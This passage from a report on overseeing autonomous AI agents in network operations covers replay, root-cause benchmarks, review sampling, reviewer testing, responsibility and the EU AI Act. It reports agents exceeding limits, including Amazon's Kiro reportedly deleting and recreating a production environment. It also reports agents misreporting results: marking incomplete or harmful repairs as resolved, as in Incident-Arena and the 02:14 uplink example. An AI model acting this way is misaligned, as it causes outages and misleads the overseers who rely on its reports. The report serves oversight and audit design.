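A replay can also repeat a mistake if the agent's measurements were wrong. Suppose the monitoring system had attributed another port's errors to port 1/7. The saved prompt would contain the false figures, and disabling 1/7 would look reasonable in every replay. Engineers should compare the measurements with an independent source, such as the counters on the switch at the other end of the cable. Bilal and colleagues list outdated evidence among the new types of failure that language-model agents bring to network operations.

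The minimum record described earlier already contains the prompt, the response and several version numbers. Replay needs some further items:

- the system instructions and the descriptions of the available tools
- every tool result exactly as the agent received it
- the settings that control the model's randomness
- messages between agents, in order
- a snapshot of the network's configurations, forwarding tables and link loads.

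The snapshot is needed because a log of tool results covers only the queries the agent made. During a replay, the model might request the backup link's capacity, which the agent never checked at 02:14. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) shows how a snapshot can solve this problem. The benchmark contains 754 faults in cloud systems, each saved as a snapshot that an AI can query through the usual diagnostic tools. A company could automatically save a similar snapshot before every medium- or high-risk change.

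A snapshot can't show how the network would have responded to a different action. Clark and colleagues criticise testing agents on snapshots for this reason, since real troubleshooting involves trying something and observing the result. To find out whether raising the uplink's routing cost would have worked better, engineers would need an emulated copy of the network.

Even with a complete record, investigators may disagree about where an agent went wrong. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to mark the decisive mistake in 1,496 failed agent runs. All three agreed in 766 runs, about half. In 384 runs there was no majority, and people had to decide. *SIRCA* (2026) instead starts from a user's complaint and works back through the steps that led to it, using data that includes telecom network operations. The agent's main mistake at 02:14 would be hard to mark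 in this way because the agent failed to make a query, and the log has no entry for a query that was never made.

### How well AI systems find root causes

Investigators can also use AI to search for the cause. Researchers test this by deliberately breaking a system and comparing the AI's answer with the fault they introduced, or by using past failures whose causes engineers have established. Most tests use cloud software that runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers, so the results apply only indirectly to routers and switches.

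OpenRCA contains 335 failures from three business systems. For each one, the AI searches roughly 2 GB of measurements and logs from a half-hour period. Depending on the question, it must name the faulty component, the reason, the start time to within a minute, or some combination of these. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) cites best published scores of 34% to 47%, depending on the system. Those scores were obtained with DeepSeek-V3, an old model, so current models would probably do better.

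In the original *ITBench* (2025), agents resolved 11.4% of the incidents that involved keeping services running. A newer version, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), uses 59 saved incidents and a different scoring method. An AI scores zero if it misses any root cause. If it finds them all, it loses marks for each wrong cause it adds, so naming one right cause and one wrong one scores 50%. The best score was 47% in May. By late November, it had risen to 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

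Longer investigations did not produce better answers. At launch, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per incident and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Models that ran longer investigations tended to also list symptoms as causes.

SREGym, the benchmark by Clark and colleagues, has 90 problems on live systems, 34 of them from ITBench and the earlier benchmark AIOpsLab. The best agent diagnosed 76.5% of those 34 correctly. On 13 problems of new kinds, such as disk errors and metastable failures, the best result without background disturbances was 38.5%. No agent identified both of the interacting causes of metastable failures. Harmless disturbances elsewhere in the system lowered every agent's overall diagnosis rate, because the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly. Some found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it did not fit that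 anomaly.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on repairing 20 broken systems, over 3,000 runs. A repair counted only if it lasted, restored service under continuing traffic and stayed within the permitted scope. The benchmark did not grade the diagnosis. In tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the needed repair in 595 runs, and declared the work complete in 549 of them. The agent at 02:14 made a similar mistake when it marked the incident as resolved.

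| Benchmark | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, cited by Gopal and Krishnan | Explain recorded failures | 34% to 47% |
| ITBench-AA, by Artificial Analysis | Name every root cause in saved incidents | 56.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SREGym, by Clark and colleagues | Diagnose faults on live systems | 72.6%, or 62.6% with background disturbances, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 |
| SRE-Marathon, by Tian and colleagues | Group alerts, locate faults and repair them while new faults arrive | 41.3 out of 100 |
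| Incident-Arena, by Fu and colleagues | Repair live systems | 64.3%, GPT-6 Astra |

SRE-Marathon is the closest of these to a night of outages with many automated changes. It introduces about 60 faults in an hour, some of them through code or configuration changes that had passed basic checks. About six faults are active at once on average, far more than most companies ever face. Between 39% and 76% of the alerts, depending on the application, could have come from more than one active fault. Agents often grouped the alerts and located the faults correctly, but they almost never completed a repair in time.

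Network-specific tests show a different weakness. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Jiang, 2025) covered 54 kinds of network problem and found that larger models were better at detecting a problem but still struggled to locate it. Tseng and colleagues also gave the agents they tested a written complaint, like one a help desk would receive. When the complaint accurately described a fault, the agents averaged 0.93 out of 1 for their diagnoses. A complaint that blamed the wrong device hardly affected them.

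The agents did worse when the network was healthy, still reporting a fault in 11% to 24% of the runs they finished, depending on the agent. Typically, an agent disproved the complaint but kept searching until it found some harmless oddity to blame. When the complaint was vague, with no device names or addresses, the average rate of false diagnoses rose to 47%. If payments fail because of a problem at a bank, an engineer who asks "which network change broke payments?" invites the AI to blame one. It would be better to give exact times and addresses and ask whether any network change could explain the failures.

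In about 30% of cases in Lyu's tests, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 diagnoses and found that correct ones often left out links in the chain from the fault to the symptom. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that older datasets do not reveal these omissions because they label only the cause. An investigator needs the whole chain because a safeguard at any link might have stopped the outage.

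Local knowledge improves the results. Gopal and Krishnan had an AI study the known causes of past failures on one system and write rules for telling faults apart. On a sister system, the rules raised the share of fully correct answers from 14.1% to 35.9%. Removing a fixed five-step reasoning procedure also seemed to help, and much of that gain came from dropping an instruction to favour the earliest anomaly. These differences were too uncertain to be conclusive, but they suggest caution about ranking changes by timing alone. A network team could write similar rules from some of its past outages and test them on the rest.

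A high overall score may not apply to a particular company's network. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, warn that a lead in a score averaged over several systems does not show which systems the lead holds on. So a buyer should ask for results on similar equipment, or replay some of the company's past outages.

Evidence from real operations is thinner. Tseng and colleagues list diagnostic systems in use at ByteDance, Meta and Alibaba, but say the developers tested them on real faults with accurate reports. Those tests left out false alarms, which are a major problem in practice. In Kazuya's transcript, Howard describes giving an AI assistant the logs and code after Amazon's October outage and asking for the sequence of events. It flagged a failure at 11:49:33 PM, more than a minute after the outage began, so it had found an effect instead of the cause. But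 this narrowed the search to the right part of the logs, and the engineers worked out the rest.

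## Reviewing automated changes: how often and how many

Staff traced the 02:14 change only because payments failed. If the uplink had been carrying 4 Gbit/s instead of 6, the backup could have handled the traffic and nobody would have had a reason to investigate. The uplink would have stayed off, and the site would have run without a reserve until the backup failed too. To find changes like this, people have to read records even when nothing seems wrong.

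### A schedule for reviews

| When | What people examine | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Alerts for changes that a rule blocked or the agent reversed | Deal with faults that may still be doing harm |
| Daily | A one-page summary of changes by type and site, including links that are still off | Notice clusters and forgotten changes |
| Weekly | A sample of complete records | Find bad changes that nobody reported |
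| Monthly | Trends in bad changes, time to discovery and reviewers' test results | Notice a slow decline |
| Quarterly | Every entry on the allow list | Remove permissions that the company can no longer justify |
| After an incident or a change of model | The rules, similar past changes and replays of past decisions | Decide whether the agent may continue |

Few notifications should interrupt anyone. Smith and Pai recommend sending one before and one after every action, so agents making 2,000 changes a week would send at least 4,000. Most of these can go to a log. The daily summary would have listed uplink 1/7 as disabled, even on a night when the backup carried the traffic.

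Section 15 of the draft requires the operator to review the agent's rules before deployment and after any significant change to its capabilities, such as a new type of action or a new AI model. The operator must also review them after any incident in which the agent's own actions had unintended consequences. The operator also schedules regular reviews, which the draft recommends holding once a year. All these reviews concern the rules, so section 15 has no equivalent of the weekly sample.

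An annual review is probably enough for a rule such as the ban on deleting configuration sections. It is too slow for the allow list, because at 2,000 changes a week the agents would make 104,000 changes between reviews. Growing traffic can also make a permission unsafe without triggering an earlier review. A backup link that was large enough in January may be too small by June, even with the same agent and no incidents. The other triggers depend on someone noticing an incident or that the provider has replaced the model. If the company keeps records for only 365 days, the draft's default minimum, and holds the review two weeks late, the first two weeks of records will be missing.

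The draft also recommends that the agent log a warning at startup if someone has altered its rules since the last integrity check. An agent may run for months without restarting, so the daily summary should include the same check.

### How many changes to read

Suppose a fraction *p* of all changes is bad, and a reviewer reads *n* changes picked at random. The probability that all of them are good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one bad change, this probability must be no more than 5%:

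$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If 1% of changes are bad, the reviewer needs to read 299. If 0.1% are bad, the number rises to 2,995.

The formula also works in reverse. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in *n* random changes can be 95% confident that the share of bad ones is below about 3/*n*. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) uses this "rule of three" to plan tests of network agents. Its pilot found no damage to other services, but it had at most 20 runs per setup, and even 20 clean runs are consistent with a damage rate of up to about 15%.

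At ten minutes per record, reading 299 records takes about 50 hours, more than one engineer's working week. The formula slightly overstates the number needed for a single week of 2,000 changes, because the reviewer never picks the same change twice. If 20 of the 2,000 are bad, a sample of 277 records has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only two are bad, the reviewer has to read 1,553 for the same chance, over three-quarters of the week's changes. To look for such rare mistakes, a team can instead review 300 records a week and combine the results over ten weeks, provided the agent and the network stay much the same.

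### Choosing which changes to read

With time for only 100 records, the team should concentrate on risky and unusual changes. In this invented week, 20 of the 2,000 changes are bad, and the reviewers pick records at random within each group:

| Group | Changes | Bad changes | Records read | Bad changes in the sample, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, such as disabling an uplink | 100 | 10 | 40 | 4 |
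| Unusual, such as an action new to a site | 100 | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Routine, such as restarting a camera port | 1,800 | 5 | 40 | 0.1 |

A random sample of 100 changes from the whole week would contain one bad change on average, but none in 36% of such weeks. The weighted sample would contain no bad changes in only about one week in 800.

Software can help sort the changes. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a method that puts an agent's unusual actions first, and evaluates it by how many actions a person must read before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour. In a case study of business agents, *LatentRiskBench* (2026) estimates that an automated audit costs $0.0028 per action. At that price, a company could check all 2,000 changes for less than $6.

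The 40 routine records take almost seven hours to read and include a bad change in only about one week in nine. But the other groups are chosen by what the team already considers risky. If a faulty update spoiled 10% of routine changes, 40 random routine records would have a 98.5% chance of including at least one, while a sample of risky and unusual changes would miss them all. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, similarly notes that ordinary review of cases the AI did not flag can find errors it missed.

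A weighted sample exaggerates the overall failure rate, since about 5% of these 100 records are bad compared with 1% of all changes. The team should therefore scale up the results for each group separately. Four bad changes among 40 risky ones suggest ten in the whole group, and one among 20 unusual ones suggests five. If the routine records are all good, the estimate is 15 bad changes in 2,000, or 0.75%. However, 40 clean records from 1,800 routine changes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%, or 130 bad routine changes a week. Ten weeks of clean samples would lower that limit to about 14 a week.

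### Measures that mislead

The override rate is the share of an agent's decisions that people refuse or reverse. Wipro, which provides engineering services to telecom operators, treats it as a key target for autonomous networks and takes persistent disagreement as a sign that the agents need retraining. A low rate is harder to interpret. If people override only bad decisions, then

$$\text{override rate} = p \times d$$

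where *p* is the share of decisions that are bad and *d* is the share of those that people catch. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time, with reviewers who catch everything, has an override rate of 1%. So does an agent that is wrong 5% of the time, with reviewers who catch one mistake in five.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that falling disagreement may show that people have stopped questioning the agent. They suggest also tracking review times, because attention may be slipping if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is good either. The reviewers might be reversing sound changes, and the team can find out only by reading some of the cases.

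Counting successful changes is also misleading, because an agent can complete its task and silently break an unrelated service. The agent counted the 02:14 change as a success. Bracciale and colleagues therefore check separately whether every service that existed before a change still works. A company could do something similar by counting the changes that are followed within an hour by a new fault anywhere on the network. Some of those faults will be coincidences, but a rising count is worth investigating.

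The time a bad change goes undiscovered is more informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes reporting it by severity, along with the share of randomly selected outputs that have defects. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the delay into the time until a monitor flags an action, the time until a person reviews the flag and the time until someone fixes the problem. In an incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Better monitoring could have saved only a small part of the total delay.

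The monthly figures should also include the age of the oldest unread record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. If a faulty update produces 1,000 flagged changes, a team that reads 100 a week will take ten weeks to clear them. The agent should pause when the backlog passes a set limit, because otherwise it could repeat the same mistake during those weeks.

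### How well people notice rare mistakes

Reviewers who read records afterwards are under less time pressure than those who approve changes beforehand, but almost everything they read is still correct. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, yet participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

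Attention also seemed to fade quickly. Right after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Its direction fits older findings, summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), that people detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer.

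*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that students looking for cancerous cells in images missed 51% of them when only 10% of the images showed such cells. Taking the majority verdict of seven students made the miss rate slightly worse, because a majority vote amplifies an error that most people make. When two engineers review the same network change, an objection from either one should therefore be enough to send it to a third person. Two reviewers who each catch 40% of mistakes would together catch 64% if their errors were independent, and somewhat less in practice because people tend to miss the same things.

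Experts miss planted mistakes as well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. None of these experiments involved network engineers, who may do better on equipment they know. The sampling formula is accurate only if the reviewer recognises every bad change in the sample. If reviewers recognise only 40%, the team has to replace *p* with 0.4*p*, and the sample for a 1% failure rate grows from 299 changes to 748.

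### Testing the reviewers

A company can measure its own detection rate by planting known mistakes among the records. Pistillo and colleagues describe two precedents. US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. For network changes, a test could work like this:

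1. Someone outside the review team copies a real record and alters it so that the change becomes harmful, for instance by lowering the backup link's capacity.
2. That person puts the copy in the reviewers' queue but not in the audit trail, which must contain only real events.
3. If a reviewer flags the copy, software immediately reveals that it is a test, so that nobody "repairs" the live network.
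4. The team removes the test records before calculating any failure rates.

A few tests show little about one reviewer's detection rate. Someone who catches six out of ten might have a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Thirty tests spread across the team over a quarter give a more useful range, from about 41% to 77% if the team catches 18. Scoring the whole team also partly addresses Mitchell and colleagues' concern that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the scores in performance evaluations. They suggest responding to a missed test with a break, a change of task or retraining.

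The detection rate also helps correct the failure rate. If reviewers judge 0.6% of random changes to be bad and catch 60% of the tests, the true failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may well be higher, because Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate detection. People behave differently when they suspect a test.

Showing reviewers their results may improve their work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects before seeing how their first three solutions had performed and 51% afterwards, though practice may explain part of the increase. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues mixed test images with known answers among ordinary ones. When half of the test images, rather than a fifth, showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer such cells in the ordinary images but raised more false alarms. A network team could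 start each weekly session with ten practice records, five of them bad, and give the answers straight away. This would probably cause some false alarms too, but each would take only a few minutes to check.

The order in which reviewers see information may matter too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people form their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, and that they give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. A review page could hide the agent's explanation and its "resolved" label until the reviewer has assessed the measurements. A reviewer of the 02:14 change would then see that the backup link was full before reading the agent's claim that the repair had succeeded.

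### Turning findings into decisions

Removing an action from the allow list should be quick. One confirmed bad change that affected a whole site is reason enough, and any engineer on duty should be able to make the decision, because the only consequence is that people have to approve that action for a while. For minor actions, the team can set a threshold in advance, such as three harmful port restarts in a month. Often the team will only need to add a condition, such as a capacity check before the agent disables an uplink, rather than remove the action.

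If several kinds of action go wrong in the same quarter, the problem may lie in the agent as a whole. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits that test whether AI developers understand the work they are responsible for. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release its work until it had fixed the pattern. A company could likewise return the agent to dry-run mode instead of withdrawing permissions one at a time.

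Adding an action to the list requires more evidence. The team could let the agent propose the action, have engineers judge each proposal, and require 299 good ones in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are bad. It must decide beforehand which 299 proposals count. If it waits for a run of 299, even an agent that is wrong exactly 1% of the time will produce such a run after about 1,900 proposals on average. If the team will tolerate one bad proposal, it should plan for 473 proposals from the start. A lower standard needs fewer proposals. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to test automated controllers, calculates that 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, a standard that might be acceptable for restarting camera ports.

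A clean record applies only to the kind of change that produced it, so 299 good camera restarts are almost no evidence that changes to uplinks are safe. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies this principle in a method for deciding which answers an AI may release without review. Experts judge the answers that each candidate rule would release, and the method picks the rule that allows the most automation within a set error limit. For rare actions, a record can take too long to build. An agent that proposes an action five times a week needs 60 weeks to reach 299, so the company should keep requiring approval for those actions or rely on automatic checks.

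A new model also needs a new record. *agent-risk* (2026) examines when existing logs are enough to judge a change to an agent. It tested two proposed retry rules and found that the logs alone settled neither case, but rerunning only the undecided parts settled both with half the agent calls of a full live test. A network team could similarly give the new model the prompts from past incidents and have engineers review only the proposals that differ from the old model's.

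Every permission should expire after a quarter unless a named person renews it. Before renewing it, that person should check how often the agent used it, how often the change had to be reversed, and whether the backup equipment is still adequate. The monthly board can decide whether to widen the list, and should include someone from the business units that depend on the network. Mitchell and colleagues advise against giving oversight to people who benefit from approving the AI's work, and the engineers whose workload would shrink are in that position. Section 15 of the draft also forbids the agent from suggesting or drafting changes to its own rules. That seems sensible, because the agent would otherwise be requesting more authority based on evidence it had largely written itself. A separate program can count the clean changes instead.

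## Assigning responsibility for changes no one approved

The record of the 02:14 change lists no approval, but people made the decisions that led to it. Ten weeks earlier, the network operations manager had added "disable an uplink" to the allow list. An engineer had written policy 18, which counted healthy links but ignored their capacity. Someone had bought a backup link that was too small, and nobody on the payments team had asked for a payment test.

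A company would normally ask the engineer who approved a change to explain it. If no one approved it, responsibility moves to people who made decisions weeks or months earlier and never saw the change. CellStream's *AI-Controlled and Autonomous Networks* lists who might be responsible for an outage: the engineer who approved the system, the company that runs it, the vendor, the supplier of the training data and the manager who authorised the system to act alone. The article rules out the AI agent because software cannot accept professional, financial or legal responsibility.

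### Dividing the duties

Whoever grants a permission should be responsible for whether the action suits the equipment it covers. The network operations manager couldn't have foreseen the packet errors on 1/7, but could have asked which uplinks the business can't do without. Whoever sets the limits is responsible for the conditions, including a missing capacity check. The owner of a service has to identify what it depends on and how much failure the business will tolerate, because network engineers usually don't know. The supplier is responsible for whether the product works as documented.

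This division of responsibility can leave everyone with a good excuse. The manager relied on the architect's rules, the architect relied on the capacity records, and the head of payments assumed the network team tested such things. One person should answer for all the agent's changes, even when the mistake was in someone else's work.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a similar problem at companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The EU's code for these companies sets out four kinds of responsibility: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code doesn't cover a company that only runs a network agent, but the categories fit the 02:14 example fairly well.

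| Duty | Who holds it | Kind | What this person could have done before the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for all the agent's changes | Network operations manager | Ownership | Kept uplinks off the allow list until someone had checked the backups |
| Answer for the payment service | Head of payments | Ownership | Supplied a payment test and a list of the links that payments use |
| Write the agent's limits | Network architect | Support and monitoring | Required spare capacity on the remaining links |
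| Keep the capacity records | Capacity planner | Support and monitoring | Warned that 1/8 can carry only 5 Gbit/s |
| Watch the agent and pause it | Shift lead | Support and monitoring | Asked for an alert when a backup link fills up |
| Check that the others do their work | Internal auditor | Assurance | Noticed that no rule mentioned capacity |
| Fund the work and accept the remaining risk | Chief information officer | Oversight | Paid for a larger backup, or accepted the risk in writing |
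| Supply the agent | Vendor | Outside the company | Documented that the agent does not check capacity |

Each row needs the names of a person and a deputy, because a duty assigned to "the network team" may end up with no one doing it. The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. For example, an architect responsible for setting limits for 200 switches can't do that properly without seeing their traffic.

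Holding the manager responsible shouldn't mean disciplining them whenever an allowed action goes wrong. If it did, the manager would probably empty the allow list, and engineers would go back to approving 400 requests a day without reading them. Discipline makes more sense when someone ignores a warning, for example by renewing the uplink permission after learning that the backup was too small.

### The Kiro incident at Amazon

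In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one of Amazon's two cloud regions in mainland China. Amazon engineers had been using Kiro, the company's AI coding agent. The fault was in a software environment rather than a router or switch, but the dispute that followed was about who is responsible when an agent acts with an engineer's permissions.

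The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon treated the agent as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same permissions. The engineer did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally have required. A senior AWS employee also described another outage, involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer, and called both outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

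Amazon rejected this account in a public statement. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It called the interruption brief, reported no customer inquiries about it, and denied that a second event had affected AWS. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Afterwards, the company trained staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

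The two accounts disagree mainly about whether the agent's choice counts as a cause. Amazon's statement does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources also described permissions that were too broad. As Amazon says, a person with those permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't show that a competent engineer would have done so. The deletion resulted from both the broad access and the agent's bad decision.

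Amazon might have added the new peer review requirement whether a person or the agent was at fault, because a second reviewer can catch both kinds of mistake. The requirement therefore doesn't establish the cause either, though The Decoder finds it hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of simple user error.

| Possible explanation | Who would be responsible | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
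| Kiro chose an action that a competent engineer would have rejected | Kiro's developers and whoever let it act without review | The instruction, the agent's log and repeated replays of the decision |
| The engineer's role had permissions that nobody intended | Whoever configured and reviewed the role | The history of the role and the standard it should have met |
| Someone approved the deletion or turned off Kiro's requests | That person and whoever allowed the setting | Kiro's settings and its log of requests |
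| The rules let agents skip a review that engineers needed | The managers who set the rules | The policy in force that December and records of similar manual changes |

Kiro's request log may be the most useful of these records. If the agent asks for authorisation by default, someone approved the deletion, someone had turned the requests off, or the feature failed. Amazon's statement doesn't identify which happened. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both accounts and lists AI as the main cause, but software assigned that label, so it adds no evidence.

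More than one explanation may be true, as with the 02:14 outage. Excessive permissions don't remove the need to examine the agent's judgement, and if only the agent were blamed, the next engineer would have the same excessive access.

The team that runs the servers behind Kiro has since described a clearer division of work. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. An agent wrote a diagnosis within 14 minutes, and the engineer on call decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. This arrangement makes it easy to identify who made the decision, although an engineer who has just woken up may not be able to check the diagnosis properly.

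### When the EU AI Act applies to a network agent

The EU AI Act sets duties on logging and human override for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.
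- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

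None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed the four articles without changing them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Vendors often replace an agent's language model, so whether that counts as a significant design change may become important. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

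Most network agents will probably never be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the rules, and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarises three conditions that an infrastructure system has to meet:

1. Its intended use is as a "safety component", which directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.
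2. It helps to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
3. A government has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

The draft's example for digital infrastructure is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre. Network optimisation, load prediction, trouble-ticket handling and systems used only for cybersecurity are not high-risk. The agent in the 02:14 example is therefore not high-risk, even though it can stop every payment.

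The rules are harder to apply to a telecom operator that a government has designated as critical and whose agent could cut off emergency calls. The draft treats network optimisation as having no direct safety function, but the Omnibus also classes an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The draft dates from May, before the final amendments, so such an operator needs legal advice.

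The Act can also classify AI in a regulated product, such as wireless equipment, as high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The Omnibus excludes products that need an assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference, so an AI channel optimiser in an office access point is unlikely to qualify as high-risk.

Article 4 already requires providers and deployers of any AI system, including ordinary agents, to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, and companies don't have to guarantee that each employee reaches a particular level. For a network team, the training could cover what the agent checks, what it ignores and how to pause it.

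Buyers should be wary of vendors that already advertise certified compliance with the high-risk rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and that the others were still in development.

### Rules that depend on the company's business

Other rules already govern changes and logs, whether or not AI makes the change. The last column shows how they apply to a furniture retailer that runs its own network and accepts card payments.

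| Rule | Who must follow it | How long to keep logs | Furniture retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 | At least six months | No |
| Implementing rules for NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Cloud, data-centre, domain-name and managed-service providers, online marketplaces and some other digital businesses | A period the company sets | No, unless it also runs a marketplace for other sellers |
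| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers, payment institutions and most other EU financial firms | A period the company sets according to risk | No |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1, the card industry's security standard | Organisations that store, process or transmit card data | 12 months, with the latest three immediately available | Yes, for the systems in scope |
| NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls | US federal agencies and those who run systems for them | A period the organisation sets | No, but it can adopt the controls voluntarily |

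The retailer's obligation comes from its contracts with banks and card companies, because PCI DSS is an industry standard rather than a law. If the retailer obtained a licence as a payment institution in the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act would also apply. The act is usually called DORA, the same name as an unrelated research programme on software delivery. A company outside these rules may still have to follow parts of them under a customer's contract.

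Where several rules apply, the company should keep each log for the longest required period. The Smith and Pai draft's default of 365 days roughly matches PCI DSS, but Juniper's Marvis keeps action details for two months, which would be too short for a log that PCI DSS covers. Logs that identify people also fall under data protection law, which limits how long a company may keep them without a good reason.

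The NIS2 implementing rules, in force since late 2024, require companies to document configuration changes and, depending on the risk, to test and assess them beforehand. If an emergency prevents the usual procedure, companies must record the result of the change and explain why they couldn't follow the procedure. Where appropriate, logs should cover administrators' activities and changes to critical configuration files. The NIS2 directive itself, which covers many more sectors, requires management bodies to approve and oversee security measures, and they can be held liable for failures. A chief executive therefore can't pass this responsibility to the engineer who installed the agent.

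### Does an allow-list entry count as approval?

Three of these rules explicitly require approval, which could be a problem for an agent that acts alone. DORA requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes to their information systems. PCI DSS requires documented approval by authorised people for changes to network connections and firewall settings. Under control CM-3 in the NIST catalogue, an organisation can decide which types of change need formal control, but must then review and approve proposed changes of those types.

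The wording leaves open whether a standing permission is enough. IT departments have long approved routine changes as a category, such as replacing a failed disk with an identical one. An allow-list entry resembles that practice most closely when the action is the same each time, as with restarting a camera port. The resemblance is much weaker when an agent composes a new sequence of commands, because nobody could have assessed that sequence when granting the permission.

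A detailed regulation under DORA also requires the people who approve changes to be independent of those who request and carry them out. If the team that runs the agent also writes its allow list, the company may not meet this requirement. An allow-list entry is more likely to count as approval if someone in another function has signed it and it specifies the action, equipment, conditions and expiry date. A company can ask its auditor or financial supervisor to confirm this reading before turning on the agent.

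DORA's detailed rules also allow emergency changes, which the firm must reassess and approve afterwards. This could suit an agent that isolates an infected server at night, with a person reviewing the change in the morning. A firm would struggle to justify labelling 400 changes a day as emergencies.

The NIST catalogue is useful even where it is voluntary, because its controls separate problems that companies often mix up. CM-5 restricts who can make changes, AU-3 sets out what a log entry must contain, and AU-9 protects the log. AC-5 separates duties so that one person can't both make a change and hide it, and an agent's account needs the same separation as an engineer's.

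### What to agree with the supplier

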